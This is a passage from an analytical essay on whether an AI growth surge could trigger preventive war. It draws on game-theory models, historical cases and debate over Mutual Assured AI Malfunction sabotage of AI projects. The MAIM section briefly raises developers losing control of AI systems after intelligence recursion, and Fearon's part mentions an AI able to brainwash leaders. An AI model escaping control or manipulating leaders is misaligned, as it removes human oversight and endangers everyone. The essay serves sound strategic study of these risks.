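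The follower would accept such heavy losses from war because waiting does not really spare it those losses. If the leader knows how much the follower fears war, it can use that fear to demand more. The follower also has trouble making its own promises binding. If it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in, the leader would demand less, and the follower would not need to attack now.

If the shift is smaller and the leader's chance rises only to 0.55, the left side is 0.495 − 0.5 = −0.005. The follower would then prefer to wait even if war did no damage, because holding the whole prize for one period is worth more than the later loss.

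### What this implies for a growth surge

Applying the condition to growth requires a link between output and the chance of winning. A crude assumption is that each side's chance equals its share of the two countries' combined output. Suppose also that a period lasts one year, with δ = 0.9, and that the leader's output grows for only that year while the follower's stays constant.

| Leader's size at the start | Leader's growth in the year | Leader's chance of winning | Attack pays if it costs the follower less than |
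|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 50% → 52% | Never pays |
| Equal | 30% | 50% → 57% | 9% of the prize |
| Equal | 50% | 50% → 60% | 40% |
| Equal | 100% | 50% → 67% | 40% |
| Twice the follower's | 100% | 67% → 80% | 23% |
| Three times | 100% | 75% → 86% | 15% |
| Four times | 100% | 80% → 89% | Never pays |

The exact figures mean little, since a country's chance of winning a war is not simply its share of output, and its army may lag years behind its economy. But two patterns in the table would also appear in a better model. The motive for war appears quite suddenly as growth rises from remarkable rates to rates that no major economy has ever sustained. It is also strongest while the two sides are still evenly matched. A follower that recognises the surge late has less to gain from fighting, because it would probably lose. Early visibility therefore gives the follower both more time to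 catch up and a stronger temptation to attack.

Fearon stresses that a follower in this position fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than an invasion. By his account, the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 to stop one state from gaining great leverage over the supply of oil, not because anyone expected Iraq to invade America. A leader that dominated the supply of robots and AI would have similar leverage, so even a government that believed the leader's factories would never make weapons could want to stop them.

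The most disputable assumption is that the prize stays the same size. A surge would create far more to share, and a tenth of 100 is worth twice as much as half of 10. If the follower mainly wanted higher living standards, it might accept a small share of a much richer world. But a country's security and influence depend largely on its strength compared with others, so they do not grow with total wealth in the same way. The follower might also hope to win a war and run the surge itself, and then a larger prize would make war more attractive too.

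Fearon does not claim that the preventive motive is usually enough to cause war by itself. He thinks that even in 1914, fear of Russia's growth mainly made German leaders more willing to take risks that other causes had created.

### Large jumps and slow persistent shifts

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, puts the same idea in a more general form. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save between them by not fighting. In his version, war destroys a fraction d of the prize whoever wins. If the leader's chance of winning rises by D, and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, war follows when:

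D × (1 − d) > d

With a shift of 0.3, the follower fights if war would destroy less than about 23% of the prize. War is harder to produce in Powell's model than in Fearon's, because Powell lets the follower make the offers after the shift and so keep everything saved by avoiding war. If a large enough shift leads to war even then, the leader cannot prevent it by bargaining less aggressively.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the same shift of 0.3 happens evenly over ten years, power shifts by only 0.03 each year. By Powell's yearly test, the follower would fight only if war destroyed less than 3% of the prize. A moderate surge would therefore seem fairly safe.

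Krainin (2015) finds that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, because a state can look further ahead than one period. Once the leader is strong, it will get at least what it could win by fighting, however generous it is in the meantime, so the follower cannot count on more than the remainder. Suppose that two equal states value next year's benefits at 97% of this year's, and that one then outgrows the other by 20% a year. Using the same crude link between output and victory, a follower that looks one year ahead would fight only if war destroyed less than 3% of the prize. A follower that looks eight years ahead would fight if war destroyed less than 12%.

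Krainin also finds that preventive war may come only after a delay. While the follower's odds of winning are falling slowly, it can do better by collecting concessions than by fighting, and it may attack later, when a steep drop in those odds is close. Hyperbolic growth is steepest at the end, so a few calm years at the start of a surge would be weak evidence that the rest would be peaceful. However, a follower that waited too long would no longer have much chance of winning.

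Some concessions themselves shift power. A follower asked to sell the leader a vital chipmaking machine might worry that the sale would make the next demand harder to refuse. Powell shows that this leads to war only if a single concession shifts the chance of winning by at least d ÷ (1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the shift would have to be at least 25 percentage points. Letting the leader build one more power station would have a far smaller effect, though selling it the last machine it needed to automate its chip industry could conceivably be enough.

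In a model by Powell, a government's own interests can also cause a war that would otherwise not happen. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. The follower country as a whole would accept any settlement that gave it at least 40% of the prize. But suppose its ruling party enjoys four fifths of the country's share while in office and one fifth out of office. If the party expects a 30% chance of staying in office after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory, it will hold out for 78%, while the leader will concede no more than 60%. A regime that had staked its reputation on overtaking the leader might calculate in roughly this way.

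Finally, a follower might attack because peace had become too expensive. Deterring a stronger rival takes military spending every year, and Powell points out that a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence forever. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter about the Soviet Union. In a surge, deterrence would keep getting more expensive because the follower would have to match an arms industry that doubled every year or two.

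### Whether a threat of attack could stop the growth

So far, this section has assumed that the shift in power happens without anyone choosing it. In practice, someone decides to build the factories, and a government that expects to be attacked for building them might decide not to. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments that states choose to make. If such an investment is perfectly visible, the rival's threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. War becomes possible when a state can hope to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli, because its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

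For a surge this seems reassuring at first, since growth on that scale is about as visible as an investment can be. But states build weapons mainly for the power they bring, while they want growth for its own sake, and this makes growth much harder to deter. Let the status quo be worth 5 to the leader. Arming successfully would raise that to 8, and being attacked would reduce it to 2. The leader then arms only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%:

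(8 − 5) ÷ (8 − 2) = 0.5

Now suppose that the project is a growth surge, which brings the same power and also makes the country's people much richer, a gain worth another 20. The leader goes ahead unless the chance of an attack is above about 88%:

(28 − 5) ÷ (28 − 2) ≈ 0.88

These numbers apply only if an attack would destroy the whole surge. If the leader expected to keep half of the extra wealth after an attack, surging would be worth 12 to it even if an attack were certain, compared with 5 for holding back, so the threat would not deter it. A threat can stop a surge only if the follower could do lasting damage to an economy spread over thousands of sites, and the leader would be working to make that harder.

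The threat would also need a clear trigger. A government can order its army not to enrich uranium, but a surge would consist of many companies' ordinary investment decisions, and it is hard to say which new robot factory should trigger the threat. The leading country might have to forbid its companies to make profitable investments, year after year, because a foreign government objected. It might do so for a while to avoid a war, particularly if many of its voters were nervous about the surge, but few governments could maintain such a policy for long.

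The second half of Debs and Monteiro's argument applies more directly. A follower could watch the whole buildout and still go to war over something it only suspected, such as a hidden computing cluster or a plan to convert civilian factories to weapons production.

### Delaney's argument about superintelligence

Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence. Delaney expects that outsiders will have even more trouble telling what runs inside a data centre once developers keep their best models to themselves. Disagreements about strength would then make bargains harder to find. He writes that better information would probably help, but that learning how far ahead a rival is might also frighten a government into acting.

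Delaney worries more about the commitment problem. He thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone has a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and outgrowing the rest of the world is one of the routes he lists. When a state breaks a treaty, other countries normally punish it by cutting trade or military ties. A state with a decisive advantage could ignore such punishment, so rivals could put very little trust in its earlier promises. He concludes that they could have a strong, purely self-interested case for attacking first. (He calls this pre-emptive war, but with no attack imminent it would be preventive.) He thinks that if the leader could somehow guarantee to share its wealth and leave other countries alone, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

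One of Delaney's readers had studied the same question and put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, mainly because so few imagined weapons could reliably disarm a nuclear power. The gap between the two estimates is large enough to change the outcome in Fearon's model. Take two equal sides with δ = 0.9, and suppose that superintelligence either gives the leader certain victory or changes nothing. At a 50% chance of certain victory, the follower attacks unless its losses from war would exceed about 32% of the prize's value. At 10%, it never attacks. The follower first has a motive to attack at about 11%, which no intelligence agency could distinguish from 10%.

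Another reader doubted that rivals would see superintelligence in these terms. It might look to them like a harmless commercial product whose military uses emerged gradually, more like the spread of computers than the arrival of nuclear missiles. This is plausible for software, but less so for a surge in which a rival's output of steel and electricity doubled every year or two.

### Nuclear retaliation as a cost of war

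The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would have to include the possible loss of its cities in c. In the worked example, the follower attacks only if c is less than 4. Suppose nuclear retaliation would add 200 to c, twenty times the whole prize. A 2% chance of retaliation would then make an attack unattractive, even if the follower expected no other losses. A follower that rejects open war for this reason could still convince itself that a cyberattack or a deniable act of sabotage carried less than a 2% risk of nuclear retaliation.

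Fearon's 1995 model implies that a follower that cannot bear the losses of a war will not attack now or fight later, so the leader can take everything peacefully. The model leaves out the leader's own fear of war. A leader that pressed a nuclear-armed state over something vital would also be risking its own cities, so it would probably demand much less than everything.

In his 2025 chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one state conquer another that has nuclear weapons, or to give the winner of an AI race a sudden military advantage that would justify panic now. His example is North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally. Today no state can safely invade it, despite America's thousands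 of extra warheads and much larger economy. By this reasoning, even a leader whose economy grew tenfold would gain little ability to conquer its main rival, and p2 would hardly rise.

Fearon considers several ways AGI might remove this protection. If AGI could hack the systems that control nuclear weapons, the owner could disconnect them from all networks. If it could build a perfect missile shield, a rival could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. AGI could not predict the plan of a general who chose it by tossing a coin. A strike meant to destroy every enemy weapon would have to work the first time, against a system nobody could fully test it on beforehand. A brilliant design for a new weapon would still have to pass through factories and military organisations, where it would depend on thousands of decisions. Fearon admits that he has no answer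 to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in that case.

This argument is a strong reason to doubt that conquest would be easy, but a weaker reason to expect calm. Fearon warns that states whose deterrents looked shaky would race to rebuild them, which would be costly and could be dangerous. Some of the remedies would be alarming, since a government that found a foreign nuclear device hidden in one of its cities might well treat it as the start of a war. Nuclear weapons also protect a state's survival better than its wider interests. A follower could feel safe from invasion and still expect to lose its markets, its influence over its neighbours and its say in world affairs, although few of these would be worth a nuclear war.

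The follower's leaders would also have to believe that their deterrent was safe. Two other contributors to the volume doubt they would. According to the editors' introduction, Karl Mueller thinks that fear of a disarming strike could lead to preventive action even if such a strike was technically impossible. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. In Fearon's terms, the cost of war would be very high now, but the follower would expect to lose everything later, including the weapons that had deterred the leading state. The leading state could ease this fear by leaving its rival's submarines and missiles alone, but AI that is good at finding factories in satellite images would presumably also be good at finding missile launchers.

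## How states responded to rivals they could see rising

German generals were asking for a preventive war long before 1914. Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, asked for one in 1875 and 1887, and a later chief, Alfred von Schlieffen, did so in 1905, according to *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The political scientist Jack Levy sums up their reasoning as "better now than later". By that reasoning, 1905 was Germany's best chance, because Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany's political leaders did not attack then, but went to war nine years later against a much stronger Russia.

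### Germany and the Russian railways

Russia rebuilt its army largely in the open. By 1914 it had seven main railway lines to its western borders and had modernised a chain of fortresses there, according to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*. French investors bought bonds in Paris to fund new railways. In the summer of 1914 Russia approved the Great Programme, which was to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917.

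Russia's railways worried German planners at least as much as its extra troops did. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east, which would work only if Russia took much longer than Germany to mobilise. Russia expected that by 1917 it would complete its mobilisation only about three days after Germany. But Russia had also moved 128 infantry battalions from its border regions to the interior, which an optimist in Berlin could have taken as a sign of caution.

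Germany first tried to keep up, greatly enlarging its own army through laws passed in 1912 and 1913. But in December 1912 the younger Moltke, the field marshal's nephew and now chief of staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and should come soon. According to Lambi's *Epilogue Conclusions*, the army had wanted a preventive war ever since and saw its opportunity in July 1914. It thought that the Russian army lacked confidence, that a change in the length of military service had disrupted French training, and that German howitzers were better than either rival's. The generals were therefore drawn to war by the advantages they saw at that moment, as well as by fear that Germany's position would worsen.

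Historians disagree about how much the fear of Russia mattered. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later conceded that the war had been, in a sense, preventive. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted world power and used the crisis to pursue it. On that view, Russian railways explain the timing of the war better than Germany's aim. According to a review on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, Marc Trachtenberg accepts that the war was preventive but finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders. If both sides believed that time was against them, at least one was probably wrong, and misjudgement may have contributed to the war as much as any real shift in power. Germany lost the war, although it had forced Russia out in 1918.

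### Britain and the German navy

Germany announced its naval buildup in advance. Laws of 1898 and 1900 set the number of battleships, and parliament debated the funding in public. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, eventually wanted about two large warships for every three British ones, which he thought would be enough to deter Britain from fighting. He called the period before the fleet was ready the danger zone, because an unfinished fleet would be a tempting target.

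He was thinking of 1807, when Britain attacked Copenhagen, although it was at peace with Denmark, and took the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, did suggest doing the same to the German fleet, and King Edward VII told him he must be mad. In 1905 a junior naval minister, Arthur Lee, said publicly that the navy would strike before the other side could read in the newspapers that war had begun. Two years later a rumour that Fisher was coming so alarmed people in Kiel, the main German naval base, that some parents kept their children home from school.

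Britain responded to Germany's naval expansion by building more ships. The most heated argument came in 1909, over whether Germany was secretly building faster than its published programme. Anyone near a shipyard could count hulls, but workers made the guns and turrets indoors, and these took as long to produce as the hull. The British Admiralty learned that German firms had started work on some ships early and that the arms maker Krupp had expanded its workshops. One of the people who warned of this was Herbert Mulliner, whose company wanted to sell gun mountings to the British navy.

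The British government feared that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, the newest and most powerful type of warship, by the spring of 1912. Ministers had been arguing over whether to order four new ships or six, and after a public campaign they ordered eight. Germany had placed some orders early but had no secret fleet, and by the spring of 1912 it had nine dreadnoughts. When war came in 1914, Britain had 29 and Germany had 17.

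Britain had room for error in 1909 because it had larger shipyards than Germany and a much smaller army to pay for. Its mistake that year cost it some money and worsened relations with Germany, but the extra ships were useful later. A follower in a growth surge would not have the same room for error, since the leader would by definition build faster.

### The American debate about the Soviet Union

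From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials knew that this would not last. After the first Soviet test came years earlier than the CIA had expected, American officials started to worry about 1954. NSC 68, a secret policy review written in early 1950, estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by then, enough to seriously damage the United States.

Several prominent Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted to strike the Soviet Union first. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned his remarks. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. In 1954 a study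 group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff again raised the idea of provoking a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. Early in 1955 President Eisenhower approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

The United States had too few atomic bombs to win quickly while it still had a monopoly. It had 13 in 1947. A 1949 military study estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of western Europe. By the time the American arsenal could do far more damage, the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic bombs of its own. Many officials also found preventive war repugnant, and NSC 68 gave that as a reason for rejecting it.

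### American and Soviet plans against China's bomb

In the early 1960s the United States came closer to acting against China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the episode from declassified documents. American aircraft had photographed a plant at Lanzhou, deep inside China, in 1959, and satellite images became available in August 1960. President Kennedy told his advisers that a Chinese bomb would be intolerable because it would upset world politics so much.

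In July 1963 American intelligence analysts expected China to test a nuclear bomb in early 1964 at the soonest, and more probably later that year or in 1965, though they warned that an undiscovered reactor could bring the test forward. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, within the period they thought most likely. However, they had assumed that it would use plutonium, and they had mistaken a nuclear fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou. The analysts also did not know that a research centre near Beijing had produced ten tons of a compound that Lanzhou needed, so a strike planned from their information could have left an important site untouched.

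The options the Joint Chiefs listed in April 1963 included sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists in Taiwan, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. They also considered having South Korea invade North Korea to put pressure on China's border. In their covering memo, they called open military force unrealistic without Soviet cooperation. Kennedy's envoy raised the matter in Moscow that July, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. He thought a China with nuclear weapons would become more restrained. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou without losing the planes.

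Officials spent months looking for ways to attack before anyone had worked out how much a Chinese bomb would matter. In October 1963, Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded that it would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. One White House official noted that if Johnson was right, there was less reason to attack.

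In April 1964, Robert Johnson of the State Department studied options for attacking China's nuclear facilities. He granted that a successful attack would remove an immediate reason for India to build its own bomb, and perhaps one for Japan. But an attack might miss some sites and would delay the programme by only about four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. President Lyndon Johnson, who faced an election that autumn, did nothing to stop China's first nuclear test. His government kept watching the programme and looked for ways to delay it through trade controls.

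The roles were reversed five years later, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites, and the Americans made their disapproval known. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the Soviet Union seriously considered a strike, although the enquiry may also have been meant to frighten China into negotiating. China and the Soviet Union resumed talks that autumn.

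States that considered an attack often looked for a partner first. Fuhrmann records that Israel approached Iran in 1977 about striking Iraq, the Soviet Union asked the United States for help against South Africa in the 1970s, and India sought a joint operation with Israel against Pakistan in the 1980s. None led to a joint strike. A country considering an attack on a rival over its growth surge would have similar reasons to look for help, and consulting other governments would add to its response lag.

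### Two economic rises that stayed peaceful

The United States overtook Britain in total output in the 1870s, and anyone could follow its rise in published census and trade figures. Britain's best chance to stop that rise had been the American Civil War of 1861 to 1865. The British government considered offering to mediate, which would have helped the South become independent, but decided to stay out.

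Britain later made a series of concessions to the United States. In 1896 it agreed to arbitration over Venezuela's border with British Guiana, as the US had demanded. In 1901 it gave up its right to a share in any canal across Central America, and in 1903 it lost most of a dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. This fits Kim and Morrow's 1992 argument that when states anticipate a shift in power, the weakening side can meet the other's demands as they arise, so that grievances don't build up to the point of war.

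But Britain, facing two rising powers at once, gave way to the faster-growing United States and armed against Germany, which was growing more slowly but building a battle fleet a day's sail from the British coast. The United States wanted influence in its own hemisphere, where Britain could hardly defend Canada anyway. Britain evidently cared more about a rising state's aims and location than about its growth rate.

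China's growth after 1980 was faster and just as easy to see, with output rising by about 10% a year for three decades. In 2003, economists at Goldman Sachs predicted that China's economy would overtake that of the United States in 2041. They later brought the date forward to 2027, and in 2022 they moved it back to about 2035. No American government could plan around a date that kept moving in the way German generals planned around 1917.

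For most of this period the United States responded to China's growth by trading with it. It supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, partly hoping that prosperity would make China more liberal, and American companies made large profits there. China also already had nuclear weapons. The United States raised tariffs in 2018 and restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, about forty years after China's growth began. Even then, it targeted a few technologies in which it and its allies had a clear lead and did not try to stop China's growth as a whole.

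*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a 2013 post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, applied Debs and Monteiro's theory to China's navy. It argued that the United States would be well placed to deter China from building a navy with global reach, because the buildup would be easy to see and would take decades to pay off. China has since built the world's largest navy by number of ships, with three aircraft carriers, though it still operates mostly in Asia. The United States neither deterred this buildup nor fought over it; when a shift is slow, a rival can keep postponing its response.

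### Statistical studies of attacks and shifting power

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. This was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target had a highly autocratic government, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to make it less likely. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same coefficient for earlier conflict (2.845, with a standard error of 1.006). This confirms the calculation but is not an independent test, because it used the same cases.

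The finding about retaliation is hard to reconcile with some individual cases. According to Fuhrmann, the expected military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing nuclear sites in China and, in 1994, in North Korea. Fear of condemnation helped dissuade India from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant. The mismatch may arise because the study counts serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks. Fear of retaliation can stop a government from attacking without stopping its officials from drawing up plans.

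Most attacks on nuclear facilities took place during wars. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two in peacetime up to January 2012, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Iraq and Syria each had one main plant and had fought Israel before. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because Iran and Israel had never fought a war directly and Iran's facilities were scattered and perhaps partly hidden. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel and Iran had exchanged missile strikes the year before, so the attack contradicts the forecast but fits the finding about earlier conflict. It also suggests that scattering facilities gives limited protection against a determined attacker.

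*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) tests the theory more directly. Ordinary measures of strength cover only the present, so Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future chance of winning a war. When a state's forecast rose, other states became more likely to start a war against that state. The result supports the theory, but the model's forecasts may differ from what leaders believed at the time. In 1909, for example, a good model would probably have predicted fewer German dreadnoughts than British ministers did.

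According to a mathematical model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), unlikely but extreme shifts in power may be the most dangerous kind. An AI growth surge would be such a shift, at least in the view of most economists. The article does not test this result on historical data, but it does test another of the model's predictions. It finds some evidence that, from 1816 to 1992, war between major powers was more likely when interest on government debt was higher.

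Researchers also disagree about how many wars are preventive. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classifies 29% of 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 as pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33%. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, finds that since 1648 rising and dominant powers have fought far more often for standing (their rank among other states) than for security or material gain. He sees no support in his data for rationalist theories such as Fearon's. Both results depend on how researchers assign motives to governments that usually had several. For example, whether 1914 counts as preventive can depend on whether a researcher emphasises Germany's fear of Russia or its ambition.

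### What the historical samples leave out

A list of wars cannot show how often a visible rise leads to war, because it omits the rises that ended peacefully. Adding the peaceful cases helps, but some only look peaceful because officials kept their plans secret. Historians did not publicly document Kennedy's interest in attacking China until 1988. The data probably include too few Soviet and Chinese plans, because those countries' records are much harder to consult than American ones.

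The historical record also omits states that gave up a buildup because they feared an attack, since they never became rising powers. If there were many such states, threats work better than the record suggests. The study of nuclear programmes excludes targets that already had nuclear weapons, such as China in 1969, so it offers little evidence about the United States and China today.

The most important difference between these historical cases and an AI growth surge is speed. The table shows how long the ratio of two economies' sizes takes to double at different growth rates. The first two rows use estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, and the last two are hypothetical.

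| Rising economy and its rival | Growth of each per year | Time for the ratio to double |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Britain, 1870–1913 | 2.8% and 1.9% | 79 years |
| United States and Britain, 1870–1913 | 3.9% and 1.9% | 36 years |
| China and the United States, 1980–2010 | 10% and 2.8% | 10 years |
| Moderate surge | 30% and 3% | 3 years |
| Fast surge | 100% and 3% | 1 year |

In the past, the shifts in power that were as fast as an AI growth surge came from weapons. Russia's army programme was to take about three years, and a country can go from having no atomic bomb to having one in a single day. Serious planning for preventive war clustered around these programmes, which gave planners a date to worry about. Krainin finds that slow, persistent shifts can also cause war, which is a reason not to dismiss the risk from ordinary growth, but Britain and the United States both tolerated such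 growth in their rivals for decades.

A growth surge would unfold as quickly as a weapons programme but on the scale of a whole economy. An attacker would therefore have no single target like Iraq's reactor, although some plants might be much harder to replace than others.

Peaceful adjustment to an AI growth surge would have to happen much faster than in the past. Britain made its main concessions to the United States over about eight years, during which the American economy grew by roughly a third. An economy that doubled every year would grow 256-fold in the same time.

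## Threats and acts of sabotage against AI infrastructure

A rival that refuses to give way but does not want a war could try sabotage. The best-known plan is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They wrote about a race to superintelligence and said little about factories, so their argument needs some adapting to fit a growth surge.

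### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state with sole access to superintelligence could invent and build new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even get around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Because of the commitment problem, its rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would threaten to disable a project to build superintelligence before it succeeded.

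*Superintelligence Strategy* argues mainly for deterring "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. This could start an intelligence explosion and turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The developers might also lose control of the resulting systems, which would endanger their country's allies as well as its enemies.

MAIM's ladder of responses starts with espionage. The next steps are covert sabotage, which the developer might mistake for ordinary faults, and open cyberattacks. Physical strikes come near the top. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that these strikes could target energy infrastructure as well as computing. Each step is supposed to show that the rival opposes the project and is prepared to go further.

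Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already carry out these threats. Advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that operators cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on its AI.

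Several measures are meant to keep the threats from leading to war. Governments would tell each other which kinds of AI project they would disrupt, and revise the list as the technology changed. Companies would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and would deliberately leave them partly vulnerable, because heavy protection could alarm rivals. States could also verify where chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres.

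### Objections on red lines, timing and escalation

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a missile attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Large training runs are also now a legitimate commercial activity, so they doubt that leaders would regard one as an act of war that would justify the illegitimate step of bombing a data centre.

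Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without an exact one. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout within minutes, whereas the share of a company's research that AI does is a matter of degree, and outsiders would have to rely on spies or the company's own figures to estimate it.

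In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller explains why governments may still prefer to keep their red lines vague. A precise red line tells an opponent how far it can safely go. Leaders also dislike commitments that limit their choices. American and Russian leaders have often failed to enforce their red lines over the past decade.

Timing is a second difficulty. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, which they consider plenty of time. That would be enough for a government that already had spies in place, an agreed trigger and a prepared response. But with the eighteen-month response lag assumed earlier, a six-month recursion would end a year before the rival acted.

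MAIM could also escalate into the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on an American data centre to be even more dangerous. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat to attack would not be credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes the more practical objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

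Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states would spy on and threaten each other's projects anyway, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that rejecting MAIM would end sabotage. It is a weaker argument for adopting MAIM, because a government that has publicly promised to sabotage certain projects has given itself a new reason to act in a crisis.

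The threat might also fail to deter anyone. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a country which stops its project under threat loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. It may as well continue and hope to avoid an attack, especially in a growth surge, when it would keep some of the extra wealth even if it were attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if the leading country continues, because that country would have to spend resources on protection and might choose less alarming research methods. They add that if it hardened its sites and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have ample proof of its hostile intentions.

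### What the leader can do to avert an attack

Mueller considers the same problem from the perspective of the country that might be attacked, and focuses on deterrence. He thinks AI competition would lead to war only if it gave leaders a new motive to use force and if deterrence then failed.

One approach is to make attacks unlikely to succeed by hiding, hardening or defending sites and keeping spare capacity. Most of the cost is upfront, whether or not anyone ever attacks, and a partial defence may achieve little because the attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Defence also works less well against cheap methods, because a government that can make an attempt for almost nothing may try even if it will probably fail.

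A state leading the AI race could instead threaten to retaliate. Threatening the attacker's AI industry might not be enough, since a state that is losing the race could welcome an exchange that set back both sides. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which would be hard to believe as a response to a small attack. The leader would also have to know who was responsible. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a saboteur might hope to stay hidden. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide probably do less damage.

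Wildeford and Delaney list the difficulty of identifying saboteurs as a weakness of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that the prospect of losing its project can deter a company even if it doesn't know who would destroy it. Both points can be true. Anonymity makes sabotage more tempting by weakening the leader's threat to retaliate, but an anonymous saboteur cannot easily tell the leader how to make the sabotage stop.

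The remaining approach is to make peace more attractive, for instance by sharing technology or being open about plans. Mueller mentions deliberately leaving AI sites vulnerable, as MAIM recommends, but doubts that the United States could easily do so because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies. A leading country also cannot both fully protect its sites and reassure its rivals by leaving those sites exposed.

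Mueller's later work puts more weight on protection. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and building defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first. Greater resilience threatens nobody directly, but it would remove the leverage that MAIM depends on.

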